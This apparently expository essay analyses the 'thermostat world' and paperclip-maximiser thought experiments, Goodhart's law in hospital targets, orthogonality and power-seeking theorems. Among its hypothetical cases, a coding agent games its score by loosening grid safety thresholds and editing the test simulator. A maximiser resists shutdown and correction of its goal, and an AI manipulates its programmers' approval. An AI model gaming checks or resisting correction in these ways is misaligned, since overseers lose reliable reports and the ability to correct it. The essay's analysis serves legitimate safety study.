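# Simple Utility Functions and the Risk of a World Filled with Thermostats

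## Utility functions, proxies and the argument about thermostats

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers more. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe choice, and AI researchers use them to specify what an AI agent should aim at. A long-standing worry in AI safety is that a simple utility function becomes dangerous when a very capable agent pursues it, because the outcome with the highest number may be one that nobody wanted. In one illustration, the thermostat case, an AI system tasked with satisfying as many goals as possible converts the world into thermostats, each holding its own temperature steady. The case has no known author. It is useful because it combines several claims, some about machines and some about ethics, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others.

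### Utility functions and maximisers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the basic idea through a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The walker gives a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while lugging an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. The chance of rain is 60%. To score an act, the walker multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the act leads to it, then adds up the results:

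EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here EU(A) is the expected utility of act A, and the sum runs over all outcomes o. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice.

The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the three utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead. The ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Anyone who writes a utility function for an agent therefore has to get the differences in utility between outcomes right, as well as their ranking.

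A maximiser is an agent that picks whatever action it expects to yield the highest value of its utility function. *Artificial Intelligence*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, puts maximisers at the top of a five-step classification of agents, from simplest to most sophisticated, which *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) summarises. The example there is a robot taxi that scores routes by time, cost and comfort and takes the best one overall. Simple reflex agents, which follow fixed rules to react to what they currently sense, are at the bottom. A thermostat is a simple reflex agent, so in the thermostat case a maximiser fills the world with agents of the simplest kind.

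The theory of utility functions does not determine what an agent should want. For example, it does not require anyone to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, as an entry titled *utility function* on the discussion site LessWrong points out. The entry also distinguishes utility functions from utilitarianism, the moral view that one should bring about the greatest total of well-being. A utility function does not have to value every extra unit of a good equally. Most people would take a certain million dollars over an even chance of slightly more than two million, because the second million adds less to their lives than the first. The designer chooses whether a function gives the same credit for the billionth unit as for the first.

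How much good or harm an agent can do with its utility function depends on its optimisation power, which is how strongly it can push the world towards outcomes the function ranks highly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a way to measure this. All possible outcomes are ranked by the agent's preferences, and the number at least as good as the one the agent achieved is divided by the total. A smaller fraction means more optimisation power. The base-two logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal gives the figure in bits, so an outcome in the top millionth represents about 20 bits and one in the top trillionth about 40. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody could calculate the figure exactly for most real problems. The calculation takes the agent's ranking as given, which matters for the thermostat case because an agent with a foolish ranking can have as much optimisation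 power as an agent with a wise one.

### Proxies

Designers rarely have a utility function that captures everything they care about, because that is hard to specify. Instead they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Public services use proxies too. In 2009 the New Zealand government used the time patients spent in emergency departments as a proxy for prompt and decent care. To relieve crowding, it set a target that 95% of patients should be admitted, discharged or transferred within six hours.

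Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals using six years of length-of-stay records and 68 staff interviews. The target improved patient flow at first, mostly in the first eighteen months. Later, staff at all four hospitals described "clock-stopping", recording a patient as gone while the patient was still in the department. The records show signs of this. About one in ten stays logged at between 360 and 369 minutes should be exactly 360, but at one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011.

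Another hospital found an easier way to raise its score. Family doctors were already sending some patients straight to its short-stay unit, and from 2011 the hospital's managers counted these patients towards the target. By 2012, 24% of all its recorded emergency patients had stays of less than fifteen minutes. Tenbensel and colleagues explain that sending patients directly to the unit was medically legitimate, but emergency staff did not care for them and they took up no space in the department. Each one was certain to meet the target. The hospital's score rose from 55.5% before the target to 97.8% at the end of 2012, partly because of a new building and better management, and partly because managers had added easy cases to the count. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimises it.

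AI developers face the same difficulty with more at stake. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer whose preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates them. The designer may write the proxy by hand, for example as a count of passed software tests, or may train a neural network on people's choices between pairs of alternatives and use its predictions as the score.

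### The thermostat case

Designers might have the generous aim of helping beings get what they want. Many researchers have a similar aim. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes and criticises a broad approach to alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want) that treats human preferences as the basis of value.

The designers need to add different people's preferences together. But if utility measures only how strongly one person prefers things, there is no clear way to compare Alice's 10 with Bob's 10, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They avoid this comparison by counting every satisfied goal as one, whoever has it, and write the rule "maximise the number of satisfied goals". The rule mentions no species, which seems like an advantage because they do not want to exclude animals or minds that do not exist yet.

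*Aligned with Whom* (2022), a work on whose goals AI systems should serve, still needs a definition of who has goals, and it uses a broad one. It calls an entity an agent whenever it is useful to describe that entity as pursuing goals, and it includes organisations and governments. This definition is sensible for the work's purpose, but an objective that used it would cover a great many things.

At first the agent does what the designers hoped. It cures diseases, grows food and finds people work they like. But human goals take years to satisfy, they conflict with one another, and a person who gets one thing tends to want the next. The agent can search the whole range of possible worlds, and it looks for ways to raise the count of satisfied goals with fewer resources. A room thermostat needs a few grams of metal and plastic. It has a sensor, a switch and a set point, which is the temperature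 it acts to maintain, say 20°C. It turns the heating on when the room is below the set point and off when the room is above it. When the room is at 20°C, the thermostat's goal, if it has one, is satisfied, and the count goes up by one.

The agent can more easily set the thermostat to the room's current temperature than warm the room to suit the thermostat, and then no heater ever needs to switch on. The matter in a city, including its inhabitants, would make an enormous number of such devices, and the agent has no reason to stop at one city. It eventually turns all available matter into copies of one small pattern, which is called tiling. The result is the thermostat world, in which everything has become thermostats at their set point. This can happen without the agent breaking down or misreading its instructions, because no other reachable world scores higher on the measure it was built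 to raise.

The thermostat argument resembles an earlier puzzle about people. In May 2007 a member of an online utilitarian forum, writing as DanielLC, asked whether it would not be far easier to change people's preferences to fit the universe than to change the universe to fit their preferences. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010) applied the question to AI. An AI that maximises the summed utilities of everyone who exists in a history of the world might kill everyone now alive and create new people who are easier to satisfy, or it might persuade the living to be content with things as they are. In the thermostat case, the satisfied replacements are not people at all. The better-known paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips, has a goal unrelated to what its victims want.

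### The six premises

Six premises carry the argument from the designers' instruction to a conclusion about real AI systems:

1. The objective counts any satisfied goal, no matter who or what has it.
2. A thermostat has a goal.
3. A maximiser of a total fills the world with the cheapest thing that counts.
4. Nothing matters to a thermostat, so the resulting world is worthless.
5. Other objectives that people write or train will be wrong in similar ways, and strong optimisation will find the error.
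6. AI systems may come to pursue such objectives hard enough for this to matter.

Premise 1 is part of the story, so there is little to dispute in it. Premise 2 depends on what a goal is. *Agents and Devices* (2018) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a thermostat is a borderline case between a device and an agent. We can describe it as a device that starts heating when the temperature falls too low, or as an agent that keeps the temperature near the chosen value, and neither description is much simpler than the other.

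The argument needs both premise 2 and premise 4, but defending either one makes the other harder to defend. The thermostat must have enough of a goal to be counted, but so little inner life that its success is worth nothing. Crediting thermostats with real wants supports premise 2 but makes premise 4 harder to believe. Insisting that a thermostat is only a switch, in order to defend premise 4, gives the designers a reason to say that it never had a goal. The argument works only if some sense of "goal" is minimal enough to apply to a switch and still natural enough for competent designers to write into an objective.

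Premise 3 is about arithmetic and resource use. It assumes that the goal is to maximise the total and that each copy adds as much as the one before. Premise 4 combines a claim about thermostats with an ethical step from "nothing matters to these devices" to "a world of them has no value". A person could accept the first and still hold that order or complexity has some value without anyone to enjoy it.

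If premises 1 to 4 hold, the imagined designers have made a terrible mistake, but nothing yet follows about anyone else. A developer could reply that no one will write that sentence into an AI system, or that an extra line excluding thermostats would fix it. Premise 5 answers this. Marklund and colleagues grant that a designer can usually patch an objective against any particular failure once someone has noticed it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They also grant that most recorded cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores highly in a way its designers did not intend, have been harmless.

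Premise 6 concerns what AI systems are and will become. It requires them to be extraordinarily competent, since a thermostat world would be very hard to build, and to pursue objectives reasonably consistently. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, an agent that acts at random is safe because it is too clumsy to bring about anything extreme, and the danger comes with skill. It is not obvious that a program trained to continue text would pursue objectives consistently, but Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on this. They sampled the preferences of large language models and found them highly consistent, more so in larger models, so that a utility function describes them fairly well. Consistent preferences do not by themselves imply a drive to remake the world to satisfy them.

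### Two kinds of failure

The designers' objective in the thermostat world has two faults. It counts something that has no value, a thermostat at its set point, and it leaves out things that do have value. Each human goal is worth one point, so a parent's hope that a sick child will recover counts as much as a thermostat at 20°C. When a person dies, the objective subtracts nothing for the goals lost with them.

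Either failure can occur alone. Suppose the designers require the agent to first secure good lives for everyone now alive and their descendants, and let it use only what is left over to raise the count. The agent then fills distant planets with thermostats. This is a waste, perhaps a vast one, but the people still have good lives. If the designers instead count only human goals, the agent may take up Wei Dai's other possibility and talk everyone into wanting very little. Each satisfied goal then belongs to a real person and may be worth something, but people have lost whatever they valued about having larger ambitions and choosing them for themselves.

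The New Zealand hospitals had both problems. The fifteen-minute patients inflated the count without relieving any crowding. Clock-stopping produced false successes and also made it harder to know where patients were, a harm the target did not measure. One staff member told the interviewer that scanning patients out before they had physically left was "quite unsafe".

Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so outages fall, but the grid loses an important margin of safety that the score doesn't measure. To keep passing the tests, the agent edits the simulator, and the passes still count even though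 they are no longer evidence that the code is safe. The power company could prevent the false passes by locking the simulator against edits, but it would still have to think of the margin of safety and everything else that its score leaves out.

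## The paperclip maximiser and similar thought experiments

The thermostat case belongs to a family of thought experiments in which a very capable AI system pursues a narrow goal and ruins everything else along the way. The best known of them is the paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines it as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, its utility function adds up how long every paperclip lasts over the lifetime of the universe:

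U = Σ (number of seconds that paperclip i exists)

Under this function, a thousand paperclips that each last a year are worth the same as one that lasts a thousand years. The agent can make mistakes, but of any two actions it has evaluated, it must prefer the one it expects to score higher.

### Origins

The earliest known public mention is in Yudkowsky's message of 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology. He referred in passing to an intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" and remarked that this seems stupid to us only because of our moral outlook. The first known published discussion is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden held from 28 July to 2 August, and it was on his website by 5 August.

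These dates do not settle who had the idea first. Authors submit conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom may have written his before March. The paper cites Yudkowsky on other points but credits nobody for the paperclips. In 2018 Yudkowsky said on a podcast that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message that he remembered sending. Searches of the Extropians archive and of SL4, a mailing list he founded in 2000, have found nothing earlier. LessWrong's entry *paperclip maximizer* at first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and later Yudkowsky alone. On this evidence Yudkowsky made the earlier public mention and Bostrom gave the earlier explanation. The idea may have come up in conversation, or each may have thought of it separately.

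Bostrom first mentions paperclips when listing how a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field, would differ from earlier technology. One difference is that it need not have humanlike motives. It might want only to serve humanity, or only to make as many paperclips as possible and resist every attempt to change this goal. Later he describes how a well-meaning team of programmers could produce the paperclip goal by making a big mistake in designing the goal system. The superintelligence would start turning the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. He adds a subtler possibility, a "false utopia" that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

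Bostrom's paper is more hopeful than its famous example, the paperclip maximiser, suggests. He argues that an agent with a clear top goal will not choose to replace it, because doing so would make the current goal harder to achieve. This explains why the paperclip maximiser would resist correction, but Bostrom mainly uses the argument to reassure readers that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly. He therefore recommends giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal. He concludes that humanity should build one as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could protect us from dangerous nanotechnology.

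### Two readings of the case

In the best-known version, someone tells an AI to make paperclips and it carries out the instruction to a harmful extreme. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), for example, describes a system "instructed to construct paperclips". On this reading, the humans specify the wrong goal, which AI researchers call an outer alignment failure. Bostrom's text fits this reading but is less definite, because he blames the programmers' design and never says that anyone asked for paperclips.

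Yudkowsky says he meant something else. In a December 2018 tweet, he described a superintelligence whose utility function looks random to humans and happens to assign the most utility per gram to a tiny molecular structure shaped like a paperclip. The designers may have asked for something sensible, but training produced a system with a goal that nobody specified. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure. LessWrong renamed its entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* to match. Some contributors dislike the new name because they regard the two readings as separate ideas with different lessons.

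Yudkowsky's 2003 message does not confirm either reading, since its one remark about paperclips does not explain where the goal came from. But people on SL4 were already discussing how trained goals might go wrong. *Re: FAI and SSSM*, a message from December 2002, considers a system whose goals change in response to reinforcement, and warns that such a system "flash-freezes" once it can modify itself. The system judges possible futures by the goals it has at that moment, so it has reason to keep those goals, whatever they are.

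The two readings call for different precautions. Designers who fear a badly written goal can try to write a better one. If the goal emerges in training, even a perfect description of human values would not be enough, because the designers would still need a way to get it into the system. The thermostat case is an outer failure, since the designers wrote the rule about satisfied goals. Training could conceivably give a system a drive to satisfy goals of any kind, which would be an inner failure, but evidence from real systems is needed to tell whether training produces goals this simple.

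### Smiling faces and other goals

Paperclips have no moral appeal, which makes the example clear but also easy to dismiss. Yudkowsky's case of the smiling faces starts from a kinder aim. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that intelligent machines learn to predict human happiness and use those predictions as their values. Yudkowsky responded in a 2008 chapter, quoted at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014). In his example, designers train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and build an AI to pursue whatever the network classifies as a smile. The AI seems to work well during development. Later it becomes able to build things molecule by molecule, finds that the network also classifies a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smile, and tiles the galaxy with these pictures.

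Yudkowsky returned to the case in 2011. He argued that even a million training examples might not help if none of them showed a molecular smiley face, because the simplest boundary around the examples marked as happy might still include such faces. If the designers closed this gap, the AI would make as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed. The goal does not require these faces to belong to people with lives worth living.

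| Case | What the agent maximises | Proxy for welfare? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Paperclips, weighted by how long they last | No | The goal leaves out everything people value |
| Squiggles | A small pattern that emerged in training | No, since nobody chose it | The designers' aim never became the system's goal |
| Smiling faces | Whatever a trained network accepts as a smile | Yes | The network accepts pictures, and even real smiles can come apart from happiness |
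| Thermostats | Satisfied goals, whoever or whatever has them | Yes | The definition of a goal covers devices to which nothing matters |

The smiling-faces and thermostat cases both involve a proxy for welfare, but they go wrong at different points. A molecular smiley face is not a human face, so the network has misclassified it. The thermostat maximiser may classify everything correctly by the designers' own definition, so more training examples would not help. The designers' mistake was to choose a sense of "goal" in which satisfying a goal need not improve anyone's welfare. The thermostat case also raises ethical questions that paperclips do not. Nobody thinks that paperclips have welfare, but on some theories of welfare satisfied preferences are good in themselves, and on others it would be good to fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

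Other thought experiments give the AI a goal that sounds better still. The LessWrong entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* includes an AI that sets out to eliminate cancer and succeeds by vaporising all humans. Another sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and converts all available mass into computer processors. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had speculated along the same lines. In these cases the danger comes from the means as well as the end, although a proof of the hypothesis is itself worth having and takes up almost no room.

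Arun suspects in *Let's make paperclips!* that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". It might be during the construction period, since Yudkowsky's maximiser does whatever science it needs and develops the technology to colonise galaxies. But its utility function assigns no value to the science itself, so the agent has no reason to continue any research that no longer leads to more paperclips. Yudkowsky has also said that the small size of the squiggles is incidental. His argument would work equally well with giant mechanical clocks, provided that they have no value even on a very generous view of what is valuable.

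### The orthogonality thesis

Two general claims support these stories. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence does not fix its goals, so a highly intelligent agent could pursue almost any goal. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky stated it as the claim that intelligence "can be directed toward any compact goal". He added that AIs are not automatically nice, and he rejected moral internalism, the view that anyone who recognises an act as wrong thereby has some motive not to do it. If that view held for every possible mind, an AI that learned enough about ethics would have some motive to act well.

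Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He found the other statements too full of jargon to judge, but assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing. The differences matter, because a brilliant paperclip maximiser may be possible but very unlikely, and AIs that are not automatically nice may still turn out nice if their designers take care. The orthogonality thesis removes one reason for confidence, that intelligence would bring good values with it, but we cannot infer from it what values to expect.

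In *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, Stuart Armstrong treats the question of which motivations people could code into an AI as mainly empirical. He counts an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. A thermostat seems to meet this standard too, since it brings a cold room and a cool room to the same temperature.

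Some researchers reject the thesis. Waser, whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares quote, has called ethics "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", meaning that minds tend towards it as they become more capable. Human history gives this view some support. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet many have come to care about strangers and animals through reasoning. But people start with some sympathy and a need to live with others. A mind that started with neither might reason just as well and never develop that concern.

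### Resources and shutdown

The other supporting claim is instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals are usually helpful whatever an agent's final goal is, so agents with very different aims have reason to behave alike in certain ways. Steve Omohundro described several of these goals in 2008 and called them "basic AI drives". A paperclip maximiser that predicts fewer paperclips if someone switches it off has a reason to stay on. For similar reasons, it will protect its goal from changes and gather matter and energy. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that neither hates nor loves people could still use their atoms for something else.

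The same incentives would apply if a designer noticed the first few million thermostats and wanted to add a rule excluding them. The agent would have a reason to prevent the change, because it would lead to fewer satisfied goals by the agent's current count.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a simple mathematical model of the claim about resources. They divide the universe into n regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state:

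U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

At each step the agent distributes resources among the regions and acts in each one. Some actions require particular resources, so having more resources can add to the agent's options and never reduces them. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same utility. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in a region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than it took to make.

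Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live. Let u be the most utility it can get from the other regions without taking resources from this one. If a cheap lunch in the people's region would supply the resources for a plan worth more than u elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the people's region. If the agent cares a little about the region, so that the region's condition can change its utility by at most Δ, it still takes the resources whenever the plan elsewhere is worth more than u + Δ.

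They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits that read 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1010, which the agent doesn't care about, and the agent does care about a second region that reads 0000. If it leaves the people alone, it has to burn two bits of the second region to flip the other two, and finishes with two 1s there. If it burns all four of the people's bits instead, it has enough energy to flip every bit in the second region and finishes with four 1s.

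If the utility function gives the people's region ten times the weight of the second region, the agent burns bits in the second region, brings the energy across, and turns the people's region into 1111. This is good for the people only if they wanted 1s rather than, say, 1010.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue against two hopeful predictions. Some writers expect powerful AIs to trade with people instead of robbing them. The agent in the model trades only while trade yields more than force. Others think AIs would leave the Earth alone because space holds so many resources. The agent does so only if stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields, however much there is elsewhere, and every square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

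Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss the model's limits. Its agent is more or less omniscient. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's shutdown only crudely. The model therefore supports the claim about resources much better than the claim about survival.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real AI systems from theorems of this kind. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that power being useful to agents with many different goals does not mean those agents would pursue it until humanity permanently loses control. More money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

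Thorstad finds the result about indifferent agents true but unsurprising, comparing it to how he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. For agents that do care about people, much depends on the weight given to the people's region, which the model takes as given. Designers would presumably choose this weight, and Thorstad points out that they could make it large, so that the agent would prefer to move resources towards people. They could also put an upper bound on the agent's utility, make it averse to risk, or have it estimate the probability that humans would judge an act non-catastrophic and scale down the act's utility accordingly. Thorstad grants that there is more to say about each proposal, but the theorems do not show that they would fail.

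A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues deals more directly with shutdown. They prove that most reward functions, in a technical sense of "most", favour keeping options open, and a switched-off agent has hardly any. Thorstad replies that the theorem assumes almost nothing about the designers. People do not choose reward functions blindly, and we want to know what will happen given the choices they are likely to make.

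Thorstad is right that the theorems cannot establish premise 6, the claim that AI systems may come to pursue crude objectives hard enough for this to matter. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that maximises a sum, and part of the dispute is whether real systems will resemble it. Thorstad's suggestion about weights is less convincing against the thermostat case. A large weight on the people's region multiplies whatever the agent counts there. If the agent counts satisfied goals, and thermostats have goals, it will fill that region with thermostats first, so the utility function has to describe what is good for people in order to protect them.

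### Would the system know better?

Many people respond to these stories by saying that no superintelligence would be so stupid. Hibbard made this objection in 2006, after reading a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter. He wrote that Yudkowsky's AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human one. Thorstad calls this the wise fool problem and thinks it also affects the theorems.

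Loosemore developed the objection at length, partly against the story of an AI that sets out to maximise human happiness and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He says most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this. He thinks the story depends on what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the assumption that an AI cannot doubt a conclusion once it has reached it, even when its own programmers protest. A superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it often has to cut its calculations short. Loosemore thinks this knowledge contradicts an unshakeable commitment to the drip. He expects the system to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many considerations at once, as he believes human minds do.

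In the 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky replies that an AI's code makes its decisions, so there is no separate "ghost-in-the-machine", as his critics imagine, that can read the code and decline to follow it. An agent may know exactly what its programmers meant and predict their horror, but this knowledge will restrain it only if its goals give weight to what they meant. The programmers also cannot leave the problem for the AI to solve when it is wiser. They have to give it its first goals before it understands much, and an instruction to become good later needs a workable description of goodness from the start.

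I think that is too quick as an answer to every part of Loosemore's case, but it does dispose of the contradiction.

The things that Loosemore says a superintelligence would doubt are all beliefs and methods of reasoning. A paperclip maximiser can doubt and correct its metallurgy, its forecasts and even its logic while still wanting only paperclips. When its programmers protest that they never wanted paperclips, it learns a fact about them that does not expose any error in its reasoning about how to make more.

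Loosemore's argument about design is stronger. Programmers could include code that checks the AI's plans against what they say they intended. Yudkowsky agrees that this is a very good idea, but warns that an AI built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the AI would do that before checking whether they approved. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, he adds that the AI goes wrong only because Yudkowsky has let efficiency override every other directive, and that designers could easily rank efficiency lower.

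Much depends on how the check works. If the AI treats approval as a quantity to maximise, manipulating people is one way to get more of it. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates this kind of failure with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until it gets a future that scores well on the user's wish. Any future in which the user presses the device's Regret Button gets a huge negative score. The user reaches for the button, but a flaming beam falls and crushes them before they can press it. This future scores very well because the score measures button presses, not regret. If approval is instead a condition that every plan must meet before the AI acts, then the plan to rewire the programmers needs approval too. Someone still has to define approval and decide what counts as a plan, but Yudkowsky's example does not show that this is hopeless.

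The objection is strongest when an AI receives a request in ordinary language and interprets it with the same understanding it uses for everything else. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that we could ask a superintelligence to help work out what we really meant by our request. Thorstad cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, so a more capable system could presumably tell that people who ask for happiness do not want a drip. Yudkowsky's reply is stronger when the goal is separate from this understanding, as when a fixed classifier or a line of code computes the score, and strongest for squiggle maximisers, which were never trying to do what their designers meant.

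In the thermostat case, the agent's goal is to maximise a count, so it can know that its designers had people and animals in mind and still go on making thermostats. If the designers had built it to satisfy "goals" in the sense they intended, its knowledge of what they meant would have protected them, provided they had a definite sense in mind.

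## Whether a thermostat has a goal

Premise 2 of the thermostat argument is that a thermostat has a goal. Everyday speech supports this, since people readily say a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20°C. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how literally to take such talk, and AI researchers have tried to replace it with calculations. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a goal is.

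### How a thermostat works

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes a simple thermostat that turns the heat on one degree below the set point and off one degree above it. With a set point of 20°C, it works like this:

1. A sensor, in older models a metal strip that bends as it cools, responds to the temperature of the room.
2. When the room cools to 19°C, the strip has bent far enough to close a switch, and the heater starts.
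3. The heater warms the room, which also warms the sensor.
4. At 21°C the switch opens and the heater stops. The room cools until it reaches 19°C, and the cycle begins again.

Engineers call this a feedback loop, because the heat that the device triggers changes the temperature it measures. The two-degree gap stops the heater from clicking on and off every few seconds. It also gives the thermostat a tiny memory. At 20°C the heater is on if the room has been warming and off if it has been cooling, so the current temperature alone does not determine whether the heater is on.

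A simple utility function roughly fits this behaviour:

U = −|T − 20|

Here T is the temperature, so a room at 17°C scores −3 and a room at 20°C scores 0, the highest possible value. The thermostat starts heating when the room is well below 20°C and stops when the room is too warm. This behaviour only roughly fits U, because a maximiser of U would stop heating at 20°C, while the thermostat continues to 21°C. A function that is 0 between 19°C and 21°C and negative outside that range fits better.

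The thermostat's behaviour doesn't show whether T is the temperature of the room or of the sensor. In McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), a child holds a candle under the thermostat, which then turns off the furnace. If the room is cold, the candle satisfies a goal about the sensor's temperature but frustrates one about the room's. An agent that counts satisfied goals needs to know which goal the thermostat has.

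### The triviality problem

A bigger difficulty is that everything fits some utility function. A rock on a hillside, for example, maximises a function that scores 1 if the rock does what it actually does and 0 if it does anything else. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, suggest that someone could credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They also mention a well-known result about inferring goals from behaviour. A function that scores 0 for everything is consistent with whatever a system does, because no other action would have scored higher.

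If fitting a function were enough for having a goal, rocks would have satisfied goals too. The blogger niplav (2023) raises this problem for preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. If behaviour alone reveals preferences, every physical system has them, and a system at equilibrium seems to have got what it prefers. We could also assume that everyone is perfectly fulfilling their own preferences at every moment. A patient in pain would then count as satisfied, and an agent maximising the number of satisfied preferences would have no reason to find a cure. It might do better to smash rocks into gravel, which would make more objects with satisfied preferences. This definition of a goal makes Premise 2 true, but it would be useless to a designer who wanted to help people.

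The definition can be tightened by asking what difference an object makes. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan (2018) considers definitions on which a system optimises some quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A thermostat passes this test, because the room would drift towards the outdoor temperature without it. The test rules out the function that is always zero, but not the function designed to fit the rock's behaviour, since nothing else would do exactly what the rock does.

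Filan shows that the test goes wrong even with more natural goals. A lid keeps water in a bottle much more reliably than no lid would, but it is only a rigid object designed for the purpose. He admits this example is not decisive, because a definition could exclude anything that is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser. His other example is his liver, which is hard to describe simply. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine anything else it could do that would leave him with much more money, yet his liver is not optimising his bank balance.

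The test can also miss real optimisers, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. If a house has a spare thermostat that takes over when the main one fails, removing the main thermostat would not change the temperature, even though that thermostat had been controlling it.

Filan thinks a better definition would refer to what happens inside the system. He counts gradient ascent, a standard method of training AI systems, as optimisation because he can see that each step improves the objective a little. In a later review of his post, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had developed such a definition. One reader suggested that an optimiser must have some awareness of a quantity, at least two possible actions that affect it, and a connection between the awareness and the actions that tends to improve the quantity. The lid fails this test because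 it has no sensor. The liver senses blood but not bank balances, so it doesn't count as optimising bank balances. A thermostat meets all three requirements if its bending strip counts as awareness of temperature.

### McCarthy, Searle and Dennett

McCarthy thought it legitimate to say that a thermostat has beliefs and a goal. He considered such a statement legitimate when it gives the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He ascribed only three possible beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about other matters, such as whether the heat is on. Its one goal, in his account, is that the room should be OK.

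McCarthy proposed criteria for judging such ascriptions. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent and change sensibly as new information comes in, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Fewer beliefs are better if they explain the behaviour equally well. This rules out ascribing beliefs to the rock, because we can explain what it does without them. Complexity is not what matters, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but it is hard to say what a car believes.

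He conceded that nobody needs to talk about beliefs to understand a simple thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke. But he saw some advantages, such as being able to describe thermostats in the same way even when they measure temperature differently. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause turned out to be a stuck valve.

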